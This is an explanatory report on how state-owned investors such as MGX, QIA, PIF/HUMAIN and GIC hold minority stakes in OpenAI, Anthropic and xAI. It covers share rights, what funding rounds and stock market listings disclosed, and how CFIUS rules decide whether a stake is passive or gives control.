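# How foreign state investors hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI without control, and whether they can still exert influence

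## The investors, the labs and the rights that come with shares

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the American companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, are known as frontier labs because they develop some of the most capable general AI models. All three have sold shares to sovereign investors, which are investment funds or companies that a state owns or directs. The most prominent are from the Gulf: MGX of Abu Dhabi, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) with its AI company HUMAIN. xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, so xAI's investors now hold SpaceX shares.

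The sovereign investors hold minority stakes that are meant to stay passive. A passive investor shares in the financial return but has no control, no role in governance and no access to non-public technical information. Most of the contracts are private, so outsiders learn about them from press reports, company statements and the documents a company must file before it lists on a stock exchange.

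### The investors and who directs them

MGX is the only one of these Gulf investors with a stake in all three labs. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and the company launched in March 2024. G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* lists the founding partners as Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42 itself, an Abu Dhabi group that works in AI, cloud computing and data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs the board. At the launch he called MGX a "national champion". The vice-chair, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs Mubadala, and MGX's chief executive came from Mubadala.

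MGX's first money came from Abu Dhabi's government, according to people close to the plan cited by Bloomberg (via The Edge Malaysia). It has since moved away from the usual sovereign fund model of investing mainly its own state's capital. *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that MGX's first fund closed in July 2026 at $49 billion, with backers from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Those outside backers presumably want little besides a return, which gives MGX a commercial discipline that a purely state-financed fund might lack, but their money does not change who chairs it.

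An MGX spokesperson put the fund's unrealised gain on Anthropic alone at about $20 billion after the lab's first day on the stock market (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Since MGX also owns parts of OpenAI and SpaceX, each lab, regardless of its view of the UAE, has a business reason to keep its secrets from MGX.

QIA is an older and more conventional fund, which Qatar set up in 2005 to invest the state's surpluses. Qatar Investment Authority's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025) describes how the fund follows the voluntary code for sovereign investors. According to that report, the Amir, Qatar's head of state, appoints the board and the chief executive and chairs the council that endorses QIA's investment policy. Doha News reported in *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board* (2026) that when he reconstituted the board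 that year, its members included the ministers of finance, energy and commerce.

By its own account, QIA invests "without political considerations" and its management is independent of the council. A board full of ministers can pick investments for their returns, but the Amir keeps the power to appoint and replace that board. QIA also describes itself as an engaged and active shareholder that votes diligently. This is good practice under the code, but a passive stake does not allow it.

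The connection between fund and government is closest in Saudi Arabia. PIF's website lists a board headed by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, with Yasir Al-Rumayyan as the fund's governor. The Crown Prince also chairs HUMAIN, according to PIF's May 2025 launch announcement, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025). Besides investing, HUMAIN plans to develop data centres, cloud services and its own AI models, including an Arabic large language model. In October 2025, PIF and the oil company Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet for Aramco to take a significant minority stake in HUMAIN (PIF, 2025).

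In the launch announcement, PIF describes its work with leading companies abroad as a way to "transfer the technology and knowledge" that new industries need. A passive stake, by definition, transfers neither. PIF may well expect to get the knowledge through ordinary commercial contracts, and many states court foreign companies for the same purpose. Still, an owner with that aim has a use for technical information that a pension fund would not.

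Singapore's GIC, which invests the country's reserves, was one of six investors that led Anthropic's funding round in May 2026. It raises the same legal issue as the Gulf funds, because it too is an arm of a foreign government that owns part of an American lab. Comparing them helps to separate the fact of state ownership from what a particular state wants from AI. The Gulf governments have been open about their aims. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economic output by the end of the decade and that the UAE is aiming for 40% by 2031. Both are spending billions on data centres and partnerships to get there.

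### Why the labs took the money

Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, as well as data centres and electricity, which together the industry calls compute. Labs have to commit to compute years ahead, before they know what their models will earn, and for most of their history their revenue could not have covered the cost.

Anthropic illustrates how much money an AI lab can spend and raise. In June 2026 it was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Its prospectus, the document for investors in its stock market listing, disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, as Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total compute commitments at roughly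 $800 billion. The listing raised $81.34 billion in November 2026, the most any company has ever raised in a listing, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026).

Xinhua reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of the losses in the prospectus to an accounting effect rather than cash spending. As Anthropic's value rose, it had to revalue notes it had issued to investors. By his reading, the company had positive cash flow in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its need for capital therefore lies mostly in the future, as its leases alone come to more than three times the cash it held.

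The labs also do not depend on sovereign investors for most of their funds. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its spring 2026 round. Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion of that, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That left about $12 billion for everyone else, including MGX. However, $35 billion of Amazon's money was conditional on a stock market listing or a technological milestone, and sovereign funds are among the few investors that can put in several billion dollars one year and do so again the next. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor, but later changed its position.

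### What can come with a share

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. At a minimum, the holder receives part of any dividends and part of the proceeds if someone buys the company, and can sell the share at a profit if its price has risen. Large investors often want additional rights, which come in several kinds.

A vote lets a shareholder help elect the company's directors and approve major steps such as a merger. The directors form the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves strategy and large spending. An investor with a board seat may name one director, who owes a legal duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole but is likely to keep that investor's interests in mind. A board observer attends the meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote. Information rights entitle an investor to accounts, budgets or other company information at intervals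 set in the contract. A veto requires the company to get the investor's consent before it takes certain steps, such as selling itself, taking on large debts or issuing new shares that rank ahead of the old ones, but it doesn't let the investor initiate them.

A company can freely grant or withhold each of these rights. Suppose a lab called Alder is worth $100 billion. A state fund pays $5 billion for 5% of it, but its shares have no vote and it receives only the audited accounts, once a year. A private investor pays $500 million for 0.5% and negotiates ordinary voting shares, an observer at board meetings, monthly spending figures and a veto over any sale of the company.

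The size of a stake is a poor guide to what its holder can do or learn. If Alder doubles in value, the state fund gains $5 billion and the private investor gains $500 million, but only the private investor can hear the board discuss the next model and block a merger. If Alder also gave the state fund an observer, the fund could hear those discussions, but it would still have no vote and its claim on the company's value would stay the same. If Alder instead swapped the fund's shares for voting ones, the fund would have about 5% of the votes, which could not change the outcome if the founders held a majority.

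Real companies separate votes from value further than the example does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one class of shares that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on the company's value. Another class has the same claim on value as the ordinary shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic describes the holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners".

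Investors other than foreign states also hold shares on passive terms. Google held about 14% of Anthropic without votes, a board seat or a board observer, according to court disclosures from early 2025. This information comes from a secondary source, Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 cap table*, a commercial page on private-company investing.

These rights may be spread across several documents, which makes them hard to trace from outside. The company's charter, which is usually public, sets out the share classes and their votes. Separate agreements between the company and its investors usually cover information rights and observer seats, and an individual investor may also have its own side letter.

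### The committee that reviews foreign stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments for national security risks. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and the other eight members are the heads of the departments of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and Justice, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. Congress gave the committee a firm basis in statute in 2007, after a company from the UAE had tried to buy the commercial operations of six American ports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). A 2018 law extended the committee's reach beyond takeovers to certain non-controlling stakes in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

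A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation of another 45 days may follow. If the committee finds a risk, it can impose conditions on the parties or negotiate them, which officials call mitigation. Only the President can prohibit a deal, and he has 15 days to decide once the committee refers a case. Presidents have issued only 11 prohibitions, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and the committee has most of its effect before a case reaches the President. In 2025 it received 207 full notices and adopted mitigation measures for 25 of them. In seven cases the parties gave up the deal because the committee could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms.

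Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but the law requires one in some cases, including certain deals that give a foreign government a substantial interest in a sensitive business. Many companies file even when they don't have to, because clearance largely protects them from a later review. An unreported deal under CFIUS's jurisdiction stays open to review indefinitely, and that review can end in a forced sale. The proceedings are confidential by law, and CFIUS does not confirm or deny that it has received a filing, so the public cannot tell whether a particular sovereign stake in a lab went before the committee unless the parties disclose it.

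### Two aims that can come apart

A lab may offer a sovereign investor a passive stake to limit a foreign government's influence over its decisions and technology. It may also want to avoid a CFIUS review, or get through one more easily, since a stake that carries neither control nor certain rights can fall outside the committee's jurisdiction. The same terms usually serve both aims, because the rights that bring a stake under review are also obvious means of influence.

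Limiting an investor's rights does not always prevent it from having influence. Suppose a foreign state fund holds shares in Alder, a hypothetical AI lab, with no vote, no board observer and no information beyond the annual accounts. The fund's government also owns the site of Alder's next data centre and is the most likely source of its next $10 billion. Alder's managers then have good reasons to keep that government content, none of which appear in the share contract. If the limited rights also keep the stake out of foreign investment review, Alder has achieved its legal aim but may not have prevented influence, and it's possible that no agency ever asked about the data centre.

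A fund might instead insist on an observer seat, submit the deal to CFIUS for review and accept as a condition that its observer leaves whenever the board discusses technical matters. A government agency would then have to check that the observer leaves. At the end of 2025, agencies were monitoring compliance with 234 mitigation agreements and sets of conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

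## Which stakes were bought and what is known of their terms

Outsiders know much more about the purchases than about the rights that came with them. When a lab raises money, it usually announces the size of the round, the valuation and the names of its main investors. It rarely publishes how much each investor paid, whether their shares carry voting rights or which company documents they receive.

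Companies label their funding rounds by letter, so Series F comes before Series G. The lead investors normally negotiate the price, and the others accept it. A valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares, and it usually includes the new money. An investor's stake is roughly its payment divided by that valuation. The stake shrinks, or is diluted, whenever the company issues more shares to others. Investors can also buy shares from an existing holder in a secondary sale, and the company receives none of that money.

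### OpenAI

MGX first bought into OpenAI in October 2024, seven months after its launch, when the lab raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It made another large investment in 2025, in a round at a valuation of $300 billion, and took part in big secondary sales, as The National reported. In one of these, in October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. MGX then co-led the $122 billion round of March 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Varghese counts this as its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, which makes six purchases in all, four of which are listed here.

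MGX's payments are not public, but it can have invested at most about $12 billion in the March 2026 round, the amount that did not come from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so $12 billion would have bought only 1.4% of the company. MGX must have bought less than that, because hedge funds such as Coatue, D1 and D. E. Shaw also took part, according to Institutional Investor. Since MGX co-led the round, co-leading is a poor sign of how much an investor owns.

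MGX's earlier purchases could account for more of its OpenAI stake, because a dollar invested at a $157 billion valuation bought more than five times as large a share as a dollar invested at $852 billion. Dilution has since reduced the difference, but MGX's total holding still depends heavily on how much it invested in 2024 and 2025.

In October 2026 OpenAI sought more money from Abu Dhabi. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* that a group of UAE funds including MGX discussed putting up to $10 billion into a $30 billion round. OpenAI had no lead investor and presented its valuation, about $1.4 trillion before the new money, as fixed. Within three weeks it had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with up to $30 billion due to come from UAE investors and Coatue, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and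 Coatue lead*. It is unclear whether the round has closed. At that valuation, $10 billion would buy less than 1% of OpenAI. Still, the cut suggests that, even before receiving any shares, the buyers had more bargaining power than OpenAI expected.

OpenAI's largest foreign shareholder is SoftBank, a listed Japanese company rather than a state fund. SoftBank reported a stake of about 11% at the end of 2025. New shares issued in March 2026 made up about 14% of OpenAI and diluted that stake to about 9.4%, but SoftBank invested $30 billion in the same round for another 3.5%, which brought its total to roughly 13%. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the operating company, and SoftBank has no publicly known right to name one. SoftBank's stake is at least nine times the largest stake MGX could have bought in that round, but the public knows no more about its terms than about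 MGX's.

### Anthropic

The first known purchase of Anthropic shares by a Gulf state company was from the bankruptcy estate of the crypto exchange FTX. FTX and its sister firm Alameda had paid $500 million for 8% of Anthropic in 2021. The estate needed cash to repay customers, and in early 2024 bankers looked for buyers for the shares.

Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors, and its executives cited national security, according to anonymous sources in a CNBC report that The Block summarised. The same sources said Anthropic was considering other sovereign funds, including Mubadala.

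Mubadala was the largest buyer in FTX's sale of its Anthropic shares. Court filings from March 2024 show that one of Mubadala's wholly owned companies, ATIC Third International Investment Company, agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, or about $30 each (CoinDesk, *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors*, 2024). That was more than half of the $884 million sale. The Block gives Anthropic's valuation in December 2023 as $18.4 billion, which would make the stake about 2.7% of the company.

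The $500 million from this purchase went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic gained a shareholder owned by Abu Dhabi without taking any of Abu Dhabi's money. The purchase can therefore fit the usual account, in which Anthropic refused Gulf money until it changed its mind in 2025. The episode also suggests that Anthropic had some influence over who could buy its shares from another holder, and used it to treat Saudi and Emirati buyers differently. Neither The Block nor CoinDesk explains why a Saudi buyer was a threat to national security and an Emirati one was not.

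Anthropic first took money directly from a Gulf state fund in September 2025, two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a memo preparing staff for the change. It named QIA as a "significant" investor in its Series F, which raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The round sold about 7% of the company to many investors, so QIA bought less than that, but its exact share is undisclosed.

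Singapore's GIC joined in the same round and went on to invest more than $4.5 billion over three rounds. It held about 1% of Anthropic after the stock market listing, according to Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*. The figures come from TechCrunch, which attributes the stake to a person familiar with GIC's finances. No other published estimate gives both what a sovereign investor paid for its Anthropic shares and what percentage it holds.

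In February 2026 GIC and Coatue led Anthropic's Series G, which raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Institutional Investor lists MGX among the other participants, while Varghese and Ya Libnan call it a co-leader. They are probably just using different labels, since large rounds often have two tiers of leaders. Varghese also says that MGX already held Anthropic shares by then. It is unknown when MGX bought them or from whom, but Mubadala, as a founding partner of MGX, is one possible source.

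Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. GIC was again a co-leader, and its announcement (GIC, 2026) lists MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other state investment company, as significant investors. Two South Korean chipmakers, Samsung and SK hynix, joined as "strategic infrastructure partners". They are foreign but not state funds, and unlike GIC they sell parts that Anthropic needs. Large cloud companies had promised about $15 billion of the round earlier.

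No Saudi state fund appears among the investors named in these rounds. Semafor's June 2026 overview of Gulf stakes lists Saudi Arabia only as a backer of xAI. Anthropic may be keeping to its 2024 position, or Saudi investors may have preferred xAI.

### xAI

xAI took Gulf state money early and from more countries than the other two labs. In December 2024, when it was less than two years old, QIA and the Oman Investment Authority invested in its Series C, as did Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, according to Hancock. The round raised $6 billion at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. QIA came back in September 2025 for a $10 billion raise at $200 billion, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025).

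xAI raised $20 billion in its Series E, the last round before its merger with SpaceX. MGX took part in January 2026. HUMAIN, which was already planning a data centre with xAI in Saudi Arabia, invested $3 billion in February, shortly before the merger. HUMAIN said the deal made it a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI and that its holding then became SpaceX shares. It did not disclose the size of its stake as a percentage, but this can be roughly estimated.

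xAI's last valuation before the Series E was $200 billion, in September 2025. Adding the $20 billion of new money gives $220 billion, of which HUMAIN's $3 billion would have bought 1.4%. The actual price may have been higher. Press reports valued xAI at $250 billion in the merger, and at that valuation HUMAIN's stake would have been 1.2%.

The same reports valued SpaceX at $1 trillion, which made the combined company worth $1.25 trillion. xAI accounted for $250 billion of that, so its shareholders received a fifth of the shares. HUMAIN's stake of a bit over 1% of xAI therefore became between 0.24% and 0.27% of a combined rocket, satellite and AI company. This is an estimate, because it relies on press valuations and ignores any special terms in HUMAIN's contract, but a different starting price would not change it much. At the $1.77 trillion valuation that Hancock gives for SpaceX's stock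 market listing in June 2026, the holding was worth a little over $4 billion.

The merger also changed who owns xAI. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, and its affiliate Alpha Dhabi invested in SpaceX in 2022, when SpaceX had no connection to xAI. If they kept their shares, they now have a stake in a frontier lab that they never chose to invest in. State investors probably put in more money at the listing. According to a June 2026 headline from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, linked from 卜's article *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti sovereign funds were putting billions of dollars into it. The headline is weak evidence for the sums, though such investments would fit the funds' earlier behaviour.

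### What the stock market listings disclosed

The listings of SpaceX in June 2026 and Anthropic in November revealed little about sovereign investors' stakes, even though public companies must disclose far more than private ones. This is mainly because investors who own no more than 5% of a class of voting shares usually don't have to be named. US securities rules require a prospectus to list the directors, the top executives and anyone above that threshold. An investor who passes it after the listing must report this publicly.

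Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Its filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the sale, almost entirely in non-voting shares (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*). EconoTimes gives no percentages for GIC, QIA or MGX, but GIC's stake is about 1%, far below the threshold.

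MGX's profit implies a minimum size for its stake. The fund bought more Anthropic shares in the listing, as Varghese reports, and calculated its $20 billion gain from the first day's closing price of $97.17. At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion. MGX's shares must have been worth more than the gain on them, so the fund owned more than 1.1% of the company.

The money MGX had available limits how large its stake could have been. A 5% stake would have been worth $88 billion, so with a gain of $20 billion, the shares would have cost MGX $68 billion. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that MGX's entire first fund is only $49 billion, which also has to pay for OpenAI and xAI shares, chips and data centres. A stake of 1.5% to 3% seems plausible. For example, if MGX had paid on average a third of the closing price, its shares would have been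 worth $30 billion, or 1.7% of the company.

The shares Mubadala bought from FTX may come on top of this, but it is unknown whether Mubadala kept them, sold them or passed them to MGX. Later rounds and the listing would have diluted the 2.7% stake to at most about 1.9%, worth up to $28 billion at the listing price. If Mubadala kept the shares, two companies linked to the same government could each own a few percent of Anthropic without either having to appear in the prospectus. Securities rules add holdings together when investors act as a group, but outsiders are unlikely to know whether they do.

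SpaceX's listing could reveal even less about xAI's former investors. Because xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company, an investor would have needed 25% of xAI to reach the 5% reporting threshold in SpaceX. HUMAIN's stake is about one-twentieth of that threshold. The merger therefore made the Gulf holdings in xAI harder to see, just as the company that owns it became more transparent in other respects.

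OpenAI is not yet listed. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 but had not decided when to list. By October it had postponed the listing until 2027 at the earliest, and Stanciuc reports that it gave its focus on AI safety as the reason. Until it publishes a prospectus, the public has no official table of its shareholders.

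Large investment managers, including some foreign state funds, file a quarterly list of their US-listed shares on Form 13F, which covers positions well below 5% and has a column for whether the manager can vote the shares. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) dates the start of trading to November, so the first filings that can include Anthropic will cover holdings at the end of December and are due in February 2027. They could show the size of some sovereign stakes, but will not disclose side letters, observer seats or promises to the US government.

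### The purchases and their terms

In the table, D marks a fact from a company announcement, court document or securities filing, and R marks a fact from press reporting. U means the term is unknown because it does not appear in any of the announcements, filings or press accounts named above. "Own payment" is the amount the investor itself paid, not the size of the whole round.

| Investor and lab | Date | Round or sale | Own payment | Company valuation | Vote | Board role | Information rights | CFIUS filing |
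|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, OpenAI | Oct 2024 (R) | $6.6bn round (R) | U | $157bn (R) | U | U | U | U |
| MGX, OpenAI | 2025 (R) | Funding round (R) | U | $300bn (R) | U | U | U | U |
| MGX, OpenAI | Oct 2025 (R) | $6.6bn staff share sale (R) | U | $500bn (R) | U | U | U | U |
| MGX, OpenAI | Mar 2026 (R) | $122bn round (R) | U, but under $12bn | $852bn (R) | U | U | U | U |
| SoftBank, OpenAI | Mar 2026 (R) | $122bn round (R) | $30bn (R) | $852bn (R) | U | U | U | U |
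| Mubadala's ATIC Third, Anthropic | Mar 2024 (D) | Sale by FTX estate (D) | $500m (D) | $18.4bn in Dec 2023 (R) | U | U | U | U |
| QIA, Anthropic | Sep 2025 (D) | Series F, $13bn (D) | U | $183bn (D) | U | U | U | U |
| GIC, Anthropic | Sep 2025, Feb and May 2026 (R) | Series F, G and H (R) | Over $4.5bn in total (R) | $183bn, $380bn, $965bn (R) | U | U | U | U |
| MGX, Anthropic | Feb 2026 (R) | Series G, $30bn (R) | U | $380bn (R) | U | U | U | U |
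| MGX, Anthropic | May 2026 (D) | Series H, $65bn (D) | U | $965bn (D) | U | U | U | U |
| Temasek, Anthropic | May 2026 (D) | Series H, $65bn (D) | U | $965bn (D) | U | U | U | U |
| MGX, Anthropic | Nov 2026 (R) | Stock market listing (R) | U | $1.5tn (R) | One per share (D) | U | U | U |
| QIA, Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding, xAI | Dec 2024 (R) | Series C, $6bn (R) | U | About $50bn (R) | U | U | U | U |
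| QIA, xAI | Sep 2025 (R) | $10bn raise (R) | U | $200bn (R) | U | U | U | U |
| MGX, xAI | Jan 2026 (R) | Series E, $20bn (R) | U | U | U | U | U | U |
| HUMAIN, xAI | Feb 2026 (R) | Series E, $20bn (R) | $3bn (R) | U | U | U | U | U |

The only entry in the voting column conflicts with what the word "passive" suggests. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the shares on sale to the public were Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The shares MGX bought in the offering therefore came with votes, which MGX can use unless it has separately agreed not to. Those votes can't decide much, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote.

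It may also be safest to assume that the privately purchased shares carry votes. Investors in a private round normally receive preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares if the company fails and usually vote alongside them. To give an investor shares without votes, a lab has to create a special class or sign a special agreement. Anthropic did create such a class, but mainly for business partners, which fits Amazon and Google better than a sovereign fund. When a press report calls a stake "passive", it may mean that the holder has no vote, that it has promised not to use its vote, or only that the stake is too small to matter.

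The blanks in the board column are slight evidence that no fund official is a director of a lab. Companies publish the names of their directors, so a fund official on a lab's board would attract attention, and none of the accounts above mentions one. But a fund could have a board observer for years without the public knowing, because companies rarely announce observers.

Anthropic's listing made some contracts public. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the 33 exhibits to the company's prospectus include an investors' rights agreement. Such an agreement typically gives information rights only to investors above a certain size, and these rights usually end when the company lists. It would not necessarily include a side letter with a single fund. Rijo also found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts.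 The rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial.

The CFIUS column is blank because the committee's proceedings are confidential. A blank could mean that the deal went through a full review and the parties signed an agreement on conditions, that a short filing raised no concerns, or that the parties' lawyers decided they had nothing to file.

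## How US law decides whether a stake is passive

US law has no single test for a passive stake. CFIUS's power to review an investment depends mostly on the rights that come with the shares and on what the company does. The size of the stake matters in only a few of the rules. The Treasury's rules are in 31 CFR Part 800, and the trade-compliance site CustomsMobile reproduces the definitions in full.

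CFIUS can review any stake that could give a foreign investor control of a US company, whatever the company's business. It can review a stake that gives no control only if the company deals in certain technology, infrastructure or data, and the investor also gets technical information, a presence on the board or a part in certain decisions. CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a stake that brings neither control nor any of those rights, even if it cost several billion dollars.

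Sovereign funds can't avoid these rules by buying through an American subsidiary, because the rules treat every entity a foreign government controls as foreign.

### Control

The official text, eCFR's *Control*, defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" at a company. The power counts even if the investor never uses it, and it can come from votes, board seats, a contract, a special share or an informal understanding among shareholders. Important matters include mergers, major asset sales, large spending, new lines of business, significant contracts, the appointment of senior managers and policies for handling non-public technical information. At a lab, they would include signing a large data-centre lease or changing who may see a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

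The test has no minimum percentage. In the regulation's examples, a foreign fund with 7% of the votes controls a company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9% also has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives, even though the veto doesn't let it choose new ones. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats doesn't have control, presumably because one director can't decide anything alone.

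Six protections for minority shareholders, which guard the investor's money but give it no part in running the business, do not count as control by themselves. An investor may stop the company from selling or pledging nearly all its assets, or from filing voluntarily for bankruptcy. It may block contracts between the company and its majority owners, and company guarantees of those owners' debts. It may buy more shares in later rounds to keep its percentage from falling. It may also block changes to the rights of its own class of shares, and charter amendments on any of these subjects.

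CFIUS judges other protections case by case, and small differences in wording can matter. For example, the list of harmless protections includes a veto over the sale of all a company's assets but not a veto over a merger, although a buyer could acquire a lab either way.

An investor can also give up control by contract, as long as it does so permanently. In one example, a foreign company holds 20% of a business but has no control because it has signed an irrevocable agreement that completely prevents it from exercising any. In another, from CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a foreign company buys half the votes in a business and promises not to use them for ten years, but CFIUS can still review the purchase as a control transaction. A sovereign investor's temporary promise not to vote may therefore do little to show that it lacks control.

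When several foreign investors hold shares in a company, CFIUS considers whether the same state controls them. This could matter for Anthropic, because Abu Dhabi may hold shares through both MGX and Mubadala, which bought its shares from FTX. But even on the highest plausible estimate, the two together would own only about 5% of the company.

Some commenters complained that the threshold for control was too low and discouraged foreign investment. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) kept the definition of control because Congress had not told the department to narrow it and investors were used to it.

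Nothing public suggests that a sovereign investor controls a lab in this sense. The stakes are small, and none of the announcements or press accounts of the purchases mentions a veto. But a single undisclosed veto over certain company decisions could give an investor control.

### The 10% exception

A purchase is not a control transaction if the investor ends up with 10% or less of the votes and holds them solely for the purpose of passive investment. The price makes no difference. Under the definition in CustomsMobile's *Solely for the purpose of passive investment*, the investor must not plan or intend to exercise control, and it must meet four conditions:

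- It has no rights that would amount to control if it used them.
- It gets none of the technical access, board rights or involvement in decisions that would make the stake a covered investment.
- It neither has nor develops any purpose other than passive investment.
- It does nothing inconsistent with that purpose.

An investor can fail to meet the conditions about its purpose and conduct even if its contract gives it no special rights. HUMAIN was already planning a data centre with xAI when it bought its shares, and its parent, PIF, has said that technology transfer is an aim of its work with foreign companies. On a strict reading of the conditions, such an investor has a purpose other than passive investment.

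QIA's stated practice of voting diligently is probably less of a problem. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company buys 7% of another company's voting shares on the open market and qualifies for the exception. The rule would make little sense if casting those votes disqualified the investor. Private pressure on managers would be harder to defend as passive.

If an investor fails the conditions, CFIUS must apply the ordinary control test, and it may still find that the investor has no control. In the regulation's example, a foreign company buys 5% of the votes and may appoint one of eleven directors. The board seat disqualifies the company from the exception, but whether it has control depends on its powers as a whole. An investor with 12% and no special rights is too large for the exception, but it may also lack control.

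The 10% figure refers to votes, not a share of the company's value. Because Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general vote, a fund would need about a fifth of the remaining votes to reach 10%, and no sovereign investor is likely to hold that many.

The exception concerns only control, so it does not exempt all small stakes from review. A 2% stake with a board observer can still come under review as a covered investment.

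### Rights that bring a small stake under review

A non-controlling stake of any size in a TID US business is a covered investment if it gives a foreign investor access to material nonpublic technical information, a board role, or involvement in certain decisions. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company buys 4% of a business that makes a critical technology and gets the right to send an observer to its board meetings. CFIUS can review that investment, but it could not review a 9% stake that carried only voting rights and did not give the holder control.

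Material nonpublic technical information is information outside the public domain that a company needs to design, develop, test or produce a critical technology, including processes, techniques and methods. It also covers knowledge of how certain critical infrastructure works, where it is or how someone could attack it. It does not include information about a company's financial performance.

Progress reports do not necessarily trigger review either. The regulation gives the example of a fund that owns 5% of a technology company and receives a notice when the company completes a prototype. The notice does not trigger review because it contains no technical details. By analogy, a lab could probably avoid review if it told an investor only that it had finished training a model. If the model were a critical technology, explaining how the lab had selected the data or solved a training problem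 would probably trigger review.

The board trigger covers directors, observers and the right to nominate a director. CFIUS doesn't have to show that an observer learned anything sensitive.

The broadest trigger is involvement in the company's decisions about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or certain infrastructure. These decisions can range from research budgets to security procedures and strategic partnerships. Involvement includes vetoing decisions, giving advice and being available for consultation, but not voting shares in the ordinary way. A right or ability to take part counts even if the investor never uses it. For example, an investor with a 4% stake has made a covered investment if the company must consult it before licensing a critical technology.

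The definition covers rights and access that come with the investment. If a lab consults a sovereign investor because the investor's government owns the site of a future data centre, it is less clear whether the consultation comes with the investment.

### Whether the labs are TID businesses

Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered 2025* (2025) explains that TID stands for technology, infrastructure and data. If a lab is not a TID business, CFIUS can't review a foreign investor's observer seat unless the investor also has control. The infrastructure category covers assets such as pipelines, ports and internet exchange points, so technology and data matter more for AI models.

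Since its merger with SpaceX, xAI has certainly been part of a TID business, because SpaceX makes launch vehicles. These are on the US Munitions List, and anything on that list is a critical technology. HUMAIN is a SpaceX shareholder, and an observer seat at SpaceX would bring its stake under CFIUS's jurisdiction, whatever the legal status of xAI's models.

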